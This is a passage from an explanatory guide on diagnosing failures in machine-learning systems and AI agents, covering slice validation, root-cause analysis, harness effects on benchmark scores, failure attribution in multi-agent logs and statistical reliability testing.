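P(*X* ≥ 10) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁹ C(50, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.5%.

About 25 of the 1,000 slices will therefore seem to have at least twice the normal error rate. A team that saw only those 25 might spend weeks on problems that don't exist. Real discovery programs are even more prone to such false alarms, because they search for clusters of errors and can check far more than 1,000 groupings.

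The remedy is to test each suspicious slice on fresh cases, which nobody used to find or describe the slice. This table gives the probability that a slice again shows an error rate of at least 20%.

| Fresh cases per slice | True error rate 10% (false alarm) | True error rate 25% (real weakness) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 90% |

With 50 fresh cases per slice, fewer than one of the 25 false alarms would remain on average. With 100 per slice, the chance that any remain is about 5%.

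The team should use the written description to collect the fresh cases, for example by asking someone for new photographs of dogs in snow. If it instead picks images whose embeddings resemble those of the original cluster, it will learn whether the cluster is real but not whether "dogs in snow" is the right name for it. A low error rate on the new photographs means the cluster was a coincidence or the description missed what its members had in common. To tell which, the team can test the model on new images whose embeddings do resemble those of the cluster.

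The published error rate should also be the one measured on fresh cases. The team noticed the slice because its first error rate was high, and luck probably contributed to that. If developers retrain the model and compare the slice's new error rate with the first one, the model may seem to have improved even if the retraining did nothing.

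## Root cause: tracing a failure to what produced it

A team that has confirmed a weak slice, such as dogs in snow, knows where its classifier fails but not why. To repair the classifier, the team needs the root cause, a fault or condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and would prevent its recurrence. The test for a root cause is counterfactual, since the team asks what would have happened if only that fault or condition had been different. When outputs vary between runs, the team instead asks how much removing the condition lowers the failure rate.

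### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

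A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each training hospital alone, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because recognising the hospital helped the network guess the diagnosis. In total, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined images.

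A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each training hospital. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. But most of the 49 regions into which the network divided an image also provided evidence for the correct hospital, so covering the token would probably not have prevented the network from recognising it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each region's value in the last layer also depends on pixels outside the region. Covering the tokens and retraining would be a more direct test.

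Zech and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by building five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
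| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the gap between the two scores almost disappeared. The experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the score at the training hospitals. The evidence that it also made the network worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana results (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

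### Data, objective or missing test

The imbalance in the data passes the counterfactual test, but there are two other possible causes. One is the training objective, which rewards a network for using any cue that predicts the label, whether in the lungs or in a corner of the picture. An objective that penalised hospital cues might also have prevented the failure. However, the network trained on balanced data had the same objective and showed almost no gap. The objective is a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire, and doesn't explain why only one of the two networks failed.

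The other possible root cause is the lack of an outside test. Whether it counts as the cause depends on which failure the investigator is trying to explain. An outside test would not have stopped the network from relying on hospital cues, since testing doesn't alter the weights, but it would have prevented a third hospital from buying the network because of the 0.931.

Preventing recurrence, the second half of the definition, is another reason not to stop at the data. Another network perfectly distinguished scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a team that balanced the data between hospitals could still get a network that relied on the scanner. Requiring tests at outside hospitals would catch more of these cases, though not all. Zech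 and colleagues warn that a network for detecting collapsed lungs could learn to detect the chest tubes used to treat them. Such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

It makes sense to record two root causes here, the imbalance for what the network learned and the missing test for why nobody noticed.

### Five whys and the cause-and-effect diagram

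In the five whys, a method associated with Toyota, an investigator asks why a failure happened, then asks "why?" about each answer in turn. Suppose a hospital in another city had installed the pneumonia detector.

1. Why did it rank patients badly? It relied partly on hospital cues that mean nothing there.
2. Why did it learn those cues? Pneumonia was 28 times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's.
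3. Why was it so much more common? Many of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.
4. Why did nobody correct for that? The developers pooled the data to get a larger training set.
5. Why did nobody notice? All the test images came from the same two hospitals.

Critics usually object that the method produces a single chain of causes when most failures have several. The third answer has this problem. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, and Zech and colleagues believe that either factor could create a large difference between hospitals. A team that recorded only one of these factors would leave the other unfixed.

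A cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone or Ishikawa diagram, sorts possible causes into categories but doesn't show how causes in different categories combine. The team draws the failure at the head of a fish, gives each category its own rib (for example data, code, weights, prompt, tools and procedure), and writes possible causes along each rib. If the team then picks only the likeliest cause, its analysis is again limited to a single chain.

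Neither method forbids a second answer. The team can write down every answer to each "why", which turns the chain into a tree, and mark whether the causes had to occur together or any one was enough, as in a fault tree. Used this way, both methods collect hypotheses, which the team still has to test.

A counterfactual test that removes one cause at a time can also miss real causes. If the sicker patients and the generous labels were each enough to make the network learn hospital cues, removing either one alone would leave the failure in place, and the team would wrongly rule out both. The team can avoid this by removing all the suspected causes at once and then restoring them one by one.

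### Reproducing the failure and shrinking the input

An engineer needs to reproduce a failure to tell whether a change has fixed it. The first step is therefore to save everything that went into the failed run: the model version, exact prompt, settings, retrieved documents and tool outputs. If the output is partly random, the engineer also has to repeat the run. For a failure that occurs in 20% of runs, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

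The next step is to shrink the input. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer when its prompt includes 64 paragraphs of background. The engineer deletes half of them and checks whether the failure remains, then repeats this with whichever half still causes it. If one paragraph is responsible, six rounds will find it. If it takes two paragraphs to cause the failure, one in each half, neither half will cause it alone, and the engineer has to delete smaller pieces instead. Software engineers call the automated version delta debugging.

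With a language model, each round needs several runs, because one chance success can send the search into the wrong half. Deleting text can also change the right answer, so the oracle has to check each output against the right answer for the shortened prompt.

### Swapping one component at a time

With a short input that fails reliably, the engineer can replace only one part of the system and see whether the failure goes away. It makes sense to replace the weights last.

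| Suspect | A quick check |
|---|---|
| Test case | Ask a second expert whether the output is really wrong |
| Data | Read the exact input that reached the model, including retrieved documents |
| Code and prompt | Restore the last version that worked |
| Serving software | Run the same weights on the same input on different servers |
| Weights | Run another version of the model with everything else unchanged |

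The earlier checks take minutes or hours, and the repairs they lead to are easy to reverse. Retraining can take weeks, and it may hide a fault elsewhere in the system without removing it. For example, retraining a model to cope with garbled documents would not fix the software that garbles them.

Swapping the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can reveal how much it contributes to a failure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The harness shows the model each state of the game and determines what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the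 model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

Those two headline scores come from different harnesses and different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The comparisons that isolate the effect of the harness keep the effort the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
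| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The harness therefore accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The effect of effort also depends strongly on the harness. It is large on the Standard harness and very small on the Provider Adapter, so an engineer who tested only one of them would misjudge how much effort matters.

The swap shows that the low score depends on the harness, but not which feature is responsible, since the two harnesses differ in at least two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier investigation with the same limitation. Engineers noticed from the traces that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on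 the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI published only the combined effect, and separating the two effects would take two more runs, each with one of the changes. The company has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness minimal so that it can compare companies' models on equal terms, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Neither the harness nor the model is broken. The failure occurs only when they are used together, so changing either would remove it. Which one to change depends on what the owner requires.

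The most widely reported comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch story made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

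In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models, rather than to the models' weights.

| Bug | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Worse answers for some users of Sonnet 4 | The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones |
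| Output corruption, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | A wrong configuration on one type of server sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable pieces of text |
| Compiler, from 25 or 26 August | Inconsistent quality, confirmed for Haiku 3.5 | New code triggered a hidden bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next piece of text |

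The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

The compiler bug shows how a team can find a real cause and still miss a deeper one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable piece of text sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced this to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision, corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. Engineers eventually isolated that bug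 in a short program. In another example of a swap, the program failed on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The evaluations were also noisy. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. A benchmark of 500 tasks with a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An evaluation also can't detect a routing bug unless its requests are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

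Privacy rules also limited which conversations the investigators could read, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Overlapping bugs weaken the counterfactual test, since complaints can continue after an engineer removes one real cause. The engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code anyway, a sensible precaution that left the diagnosis for that model unconfirmed. The whole account comes from the company, and outsiders can't check it against the logs.

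### Finding the responsible agent and step

When several agents work together, a diagnosis has to say which agent went wrong and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this into a counterfactual definition. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

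*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive errors in 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The results are averages over two types of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

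| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best step accuracy was barely above guessing, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. For one hand-built system, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, which is enough for a developer to know where to start reading.

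Newer models and methods have improved on this, but not by enough to replace a person. *DoVer* (2025) added step numbers to the logs and gave the model the annotators' guidance, but step accuracy was still only about 20% with GPT-5. In a comparison in *AgenTracer* (2025), Qwen3-Coder found the right step in about a third of runs from automatically generated systems and 9 to 14% of runs from the hand-built one. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports that a specialised method had better step accuracy than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy so far on the same data, but finds that every method is still much worse at identifying the step responsible for a failure than the agent responsible.

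Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would happen if it were corrected, but their experts judged this from the logs without rerunning anything. *DoVer* rechecks the labels for cases where more than one step could be the right answer, for instance because the agents tried several strategies. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts to locate the mistakes. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted a mistake into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so they know where each mistake is. However, these mistakes are artificial, and some of the runs might also have failed without them if the agents' later steps varied by chance.

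### Replaying the failed run

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tackle chance directly with a tool called SymTrace, which works in three stages.

1. **Recording.** While the agents work, SymTrace saves every request to a language model or tool, every reply, the order of events and which events depended on which.
2. **Replay.** SymTrace restarts the agents and answers their requests with the saved replies, after checking that each request matches the saved one. If a request differs, the replay stops.
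3. **Live running.** At a step that the investigator has chosen, SymTrace stops supplying saved replies. It can add a repair instruction at that point, and everything afterwards happens afresh.

Two attempts that start from the same step share the same history, so an earlier random choice can't explain a difference between them. The method doesn't restore the outside world. An agent may read in a saved reply that it created a web page, but the page won't exist unless someone recreates it.

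To test the tool, the researchers ran 200 web tasks on each of three agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using the model deepseek-v4-flash. The 536 runs that failed, out of 600, make up the SymFail dataset. Three annotators independently chose the earliest step where someone could have corrected the failure, and sorted the failures into four categories adapted from Cemri and colleagues: breaking a constraint, repeating or stalling, continuing despite an unresolved problem, and acting inconsistently with a plan or result. A fourth annotator made the final decision.

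All three annotators chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Pairs of annotators agreed on the main category in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Both figures can be right only if the annotators put about 85% of the failures in one category, but the largest category holds 38% of the final labels. Changes between the original and final labels are unlikely to explain that gap, because 81% of the final annotations fully match at least one of the original three. One of the published figures is therefore probably wrong. Agreement was clearly poor for one category, repeating or stalling, where kappa was 0.37.

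Replay made failures easier to reproduce. When the researchers restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure returned in 67.97% of attempts, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. When they replayed the run up to the annotated step, it returned in 80.78%. The share of cases in which all three attempts reproduced the failure rose from 41.42% to 52.43%. The gain was about 10 points in the 71% of cases with only two or three events to replay, and about 26 points in cases with nine or more, so the method should help most with long tasks. The researchers used a language model to judge whether two failures were the same, but in a check of 72 verdicts, all five confirmed mistakes were reproductions that the model had missed.

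The researchers then used replay to make repairs. While the agents worked, fixed rules and a model judge checked for the four kinds of symptom. At the first step that was suspicious enough, SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that point, described the symptom to the agent and prompted it to reconsider.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted step, with the symptom described | 1 | 20.15% |
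| Restart the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart, with a request to reflect on the old answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart, with general criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Random step, with a general request to check it | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step, with the same request | 1 | 1.31% |

The comparison with whole-task restarts is less convincing than the threefold gap suggests. Restarting failed to repair 499 cases in three attempts each, or about 1,500 attempts, but Luan and colleagues recorded only 1,021 calls to the model for this method. Either the log is incomplete or many restarts ended before the agents did anything. The restart prompts also asked for "only the final answer" and a note on what evidence would be needed, an odd instruction for the 70 of 200 tasks that require changing a website.

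The comparison with a random step is fairer because both methods use replay and get one attempt. It shows that choosing a suspicious step and describing the symptom help when combined, but not how much each contributes. Testing a description of the symptom at a random step, and a general request at the suspicious one, would separate their effects.

### Why a successful rerun does not prove a diagnosis

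If an engineer corrects a suspected cause and the task then succeeds on a rerun, that success is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Suppose the agent fails in 60% of runs regardless of the correction. A rerun then has a 40% chance of succeeding even if the diagnosis is wrong, and three reruns have a 6.4% chance of all succeeding. In the SymTrace experiments, Luan and colleagues reran each of 54 originally successful tasks three times, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

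A rerun can also pass while the original fault remains. One SymFail task was to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. In the failed run, the system never obtained the weather records. After a restart, it still didn't obtain them, but it answered 30%, explaining that it was relying on general historical patterns, and passed because 30% was correct.

Even a repair that works reliably can suggest the wrong cause. If an agent retrieves a wrong date at step 2, an instruction at step 5 to check all dates may rescue the run, even though the fault is in the search. A general request to be careful might have worked just as well, in which case the repair's success is no evidence for the particular diagnosis.

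To support a diagnosis, the engineer should replay the run from the same step many times under three conditions: with the proposed correction, with an irrelevant instruction and with no change. The correction should produce better results than the other two. The trace should also show that the specific fault is gone, for example that the agent now has the weather records. Luan and colleagues describe the symptoms they identify as guides to where to intervene, not as proof of a unique root cause.

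### Tracing an output to the training data

If every swap traces the failure to the weights, the next step is to find which training examples led to those weights. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if developers retrained it without certain examples. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but it would take far too much compute for a large model.

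Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, replace the retraining with a calculation. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's loss on a test case *x*, meaning how far its output is from the right one, and let *n* be the number of training examples. The estimated change in this loss after removing the training example *z* is

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

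The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the loss on *z* changes as each weight changes, and ∇*L*(*x*) does the same for the test case. The matrix *H* measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. For a model with one weight, 1,000 examples, a curvature of 2 and gradients of 3 and −4, removing *z* would change the loss on the test case by an estimated 3 × (−4) / (2 × 1,000) = −0.006. Because the loss would fall slightly, *z* may have contributed to the failure.

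The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of a smooth loss function and that removing an example changes the weights only a little. Large networks rarely satisfy the first assumption, and removing a large group of examples can violate the second. *H* is also far too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Later methods such as TRAK compress the gradients and average over several trained models.

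Researchers can check an attribution method by removing random groups of training examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. The results for language models have been mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this partly to the approximations they use and partly to the assumption that a change in the weights reliably indicates a change in behaviour. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also reports that older methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the real effects. Its own method, which traces the calculation back through the whole training run, came close to the real effects, but it was tested on image classifiers and the fine-tuning of fairly small language models.

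In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues looked for the training passages behind facts that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned. Keyword search was better than their attribution method at finding passages that stated a fact, but training the model again on the passages chosen by attribution did more to raise its probability of answering correctly. A team correcting a false statement in its data therefore needs to find the passages that state it, but changing the model's behaviour may require finding the more influential passages.

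None of these methods has passed a retraining test on the full training data of a leading language model, so for now a high influence score is a reason to inspect an example but doesn't establish that the example caused the failure. The scores can also mislead when the cause is a pattern across the whole dataset. In the X-ray case, removing any one image would have changed almost nothing, because the fault lay in the proportions of data from the two hospitals. Zech and colleagues found the fault by changing those proportions and retraining, which remains the most reliable test for any developer with the resources to do it.

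## Reliability and drift: how often a system fails in use

Reliability is the probability that a system behaves acceptably over a stated amount of use, under stated conditions. Suppose a maintenance assistant is 99% reliable over one question and its failures are independent. Its reliability over 50 questions is then only about 60%, so a technician who asks 50 questions in a week has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

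A benchmark average doesn't show how often a system will fail in use or how that rate will change over time. Users send a different mix of tasks from the one the benchmark's developers chose. They also repeat requests, whereas benchmarks often give the system only one attempt at each task. Users keep using the system for months, while procedures, tools and customers change.

### Weighting failures by use

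If the assistant fails on 20% of questions about discontinued pumps and 1% of all other questions, its overall failure rate depends on how often technicians ask about discontinued pumps.

| Share of questions about discontinued pumps | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 1% = 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 1% = 10.5% |

A benchmark builder who likes hard questions might report 10.5%, while a customer with new equipment sees 1.95% from the same assistant.

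Software engineers can estimate a system's failure rate in use by writing an operational profile, which lists the kinds of use and the share of each. Testers draw cases at random in those proportions, and the fraction that fails is the estimate. Engineers can get the proportions from logs once the system is in service, but they have to model them before release.

The operational design domain of a system such as a self-driving train is the set of conditions in which it has to work. Engineers usually describe this domain by listing what can occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding how often each thing occurs.

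1. The modeller lists the things that can appear, such as track, signals and weather, and divides their properties into classes, such as weak, moderate and strong wind.
2. The modeller states how common each class is overall.
3. Simple functions describe the dependencies, for example that warm weather is more likely in summer.
4. An algorithm combines this information into a probability for every combination of classes.
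5. Testers draw combinations at random with these probabilities, then find or simulate a scene to match each one.

The modeller doesn't have to give every combination its own probability, which would be unmanageable for a railway. Each class should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could achieve this systematically, and recommends making the model as fine-grained as is practical.

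A team can also use the model to reweight old test results. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so both testers can reweight their results to 90.7%. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The tester with 100 dogs collected 1,000 photographs but gets about as much information as 340 randomly chosen ones would give. Reweighting also can't correct for a class that nobody tested.

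An accurate average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. A requirement like this has to hold for each group, and the team has to test each one separately.

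Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models did much better than combinatorial test sets in earlier experiments. The railway example shows how to build a model, but not how well it predicts failures in service. Pairwise tests are still a good way to find failures, but the share of these tests that fail does not measure how often the system fails in use.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

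Suppose a team wants to claim that its system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests that a system with *p* = 0.0001 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need 29,956 tests, or about 30,000, without a single failure. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on a benchmark of 500 tasks supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%.

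Even a system that fails once in 30,000 uses, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. The team could instead run about 47,400 tests and allow one failure, as long as it decides this beforehand. If the team extends the test only after seeing a failure in the first 30,000, a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

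Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of test cases needed to limit both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one. A team needs about 3,100 cases to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with a 5% risk of either mistake.

The failure-free calculation rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | The 30,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 300 tasks, and the variations pass or fail together | The team has 300 independent results and can claim only a failure rate below 1% |
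| The tests represent real use | The tests omit 1% of use, where the system fails 20% of the time | The omitted part alone produces 20 failures per 10,000 uses |
| The oracle catches every failure | The oracle misses 20% of failures | The team needs about 37,400 tests |
| The system stays the same | A developer changes the prompt, model or a tool | Some or all of the earlier passes no longer count |

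The most dangerous problem is leaving some kinds of use out of the tests, because nothing in the results reveals the omission. Running the tests is also expensive. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in the spreadsheets that accountants use to document an audit, and one run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $3.30 on average. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost $99,000, not including the cost of checking the results. For most agents, a team can realistically establish a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000 before release and has to learn about rarer failures from use.

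### Success on every run

Someone who delegates the same kind of task every day needs the agent to succeed every time. All-of-*k* success, often written pass^*k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different all-of-*k* success.

| Success rates of the tasks | Average | All of 8 runs |
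|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The score is lowest when every task is equally uncertain. In the last row, the agent fails just as often but always on the same tasks, so its owner can learn not to give it those tasks.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the τ-bench customer-service benchmark introduced the measure in 2024. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks.

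Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent results in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A run passed only if the final database matched the expected one. In some tasks, the agent's last message also had to meet certain requirements.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed at least once |
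|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 440 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 360 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 476 |

These counts are safer to compare than the percentages in the paper's abstract, which seem to mix two methods. Li and colleagues say they raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes out of 20 a partial credit of 36%. But the percentage for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, with no partial credit.

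GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of tasks it passed every time is nearly three times as high. It also failed 147 tasks every time, compared with 67 for Sol. At least 116 of those 147 tasks were possible, since Kimi K3 failed only 31 tasks every time. Astra would probably be the better choice for an owner who can screen out the tasks it never completes. Sol would be the better choice for an owner who can retry failed tasks, but retrying works only when someone can recognise a success and a failed attempt does no damage, and in these tasks a failed attempt may have refunded the wrong order.

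All-of-*k* scores are also very sensitive to defects in the test. Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if the test software or the connection to the model broke down. A language model played the customer. Two other models judged that 6.3% of its follow-up messages contained unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these verdicts. If such problems spoiled 1% of runs, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.

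Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in their audits. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69.2% of runs correctly but passed all eight runs on only 44.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight runs on about 5% of them, so the successes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. With only 45 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 44.4% figure is about 31% to 59%. Several of the researchers work for Modus Audit, which supported the study.

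*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents scored two to three times as high when at least one of three runs had to pass as when all three did. The drop from an agent's single-run score is smaller, because a single run succeeds less often than the best of three.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in another way. For a task with success rate *p*, their score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They conclude that overall reliability, which includes this score, improved little over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose. However, a model whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% becomes more useful while its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. Some of the apparent lack of progress could come from models that have partly learned a task.

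An average over tasks can also hide the effect of an update. If an update makes a system reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others, the overall score stays the same, but users who relied on it for the second ten will see more failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that all-of-*k* doesn't reveal changes on individual tasks, and compares repeated runs task by task instead.

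### Failures per mile

Once people use a system, its owner can count failures directly. The count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failures were counted. If an agent fails 10 times in 10,000 tasks in spring and 30 times in 60,000 tasks in summer, the number of failures has tripled but the failure rate has halved.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with self-driving cars in California, where companies must report each disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Their data cover 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, and the miles driven each month. They assumed that the expected number of disengagements in a month is the mileage multiplied by a rate that changes by a constant percentage each month. The 95% intervals in the table follow from their published estimates and standard errors.

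| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's drove about 100,000.

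The Poisson distribution, the simplest model for such counts, assumes that events occur independently, so the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that, possibly because the company changed its routes or fleet, or because disengagements came in clusters. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of Waymo's trend by √2.03, or 1.42. This correction changed the result from borderline evidence of a slight improvement to a trend clearly indistinguishable from zero.

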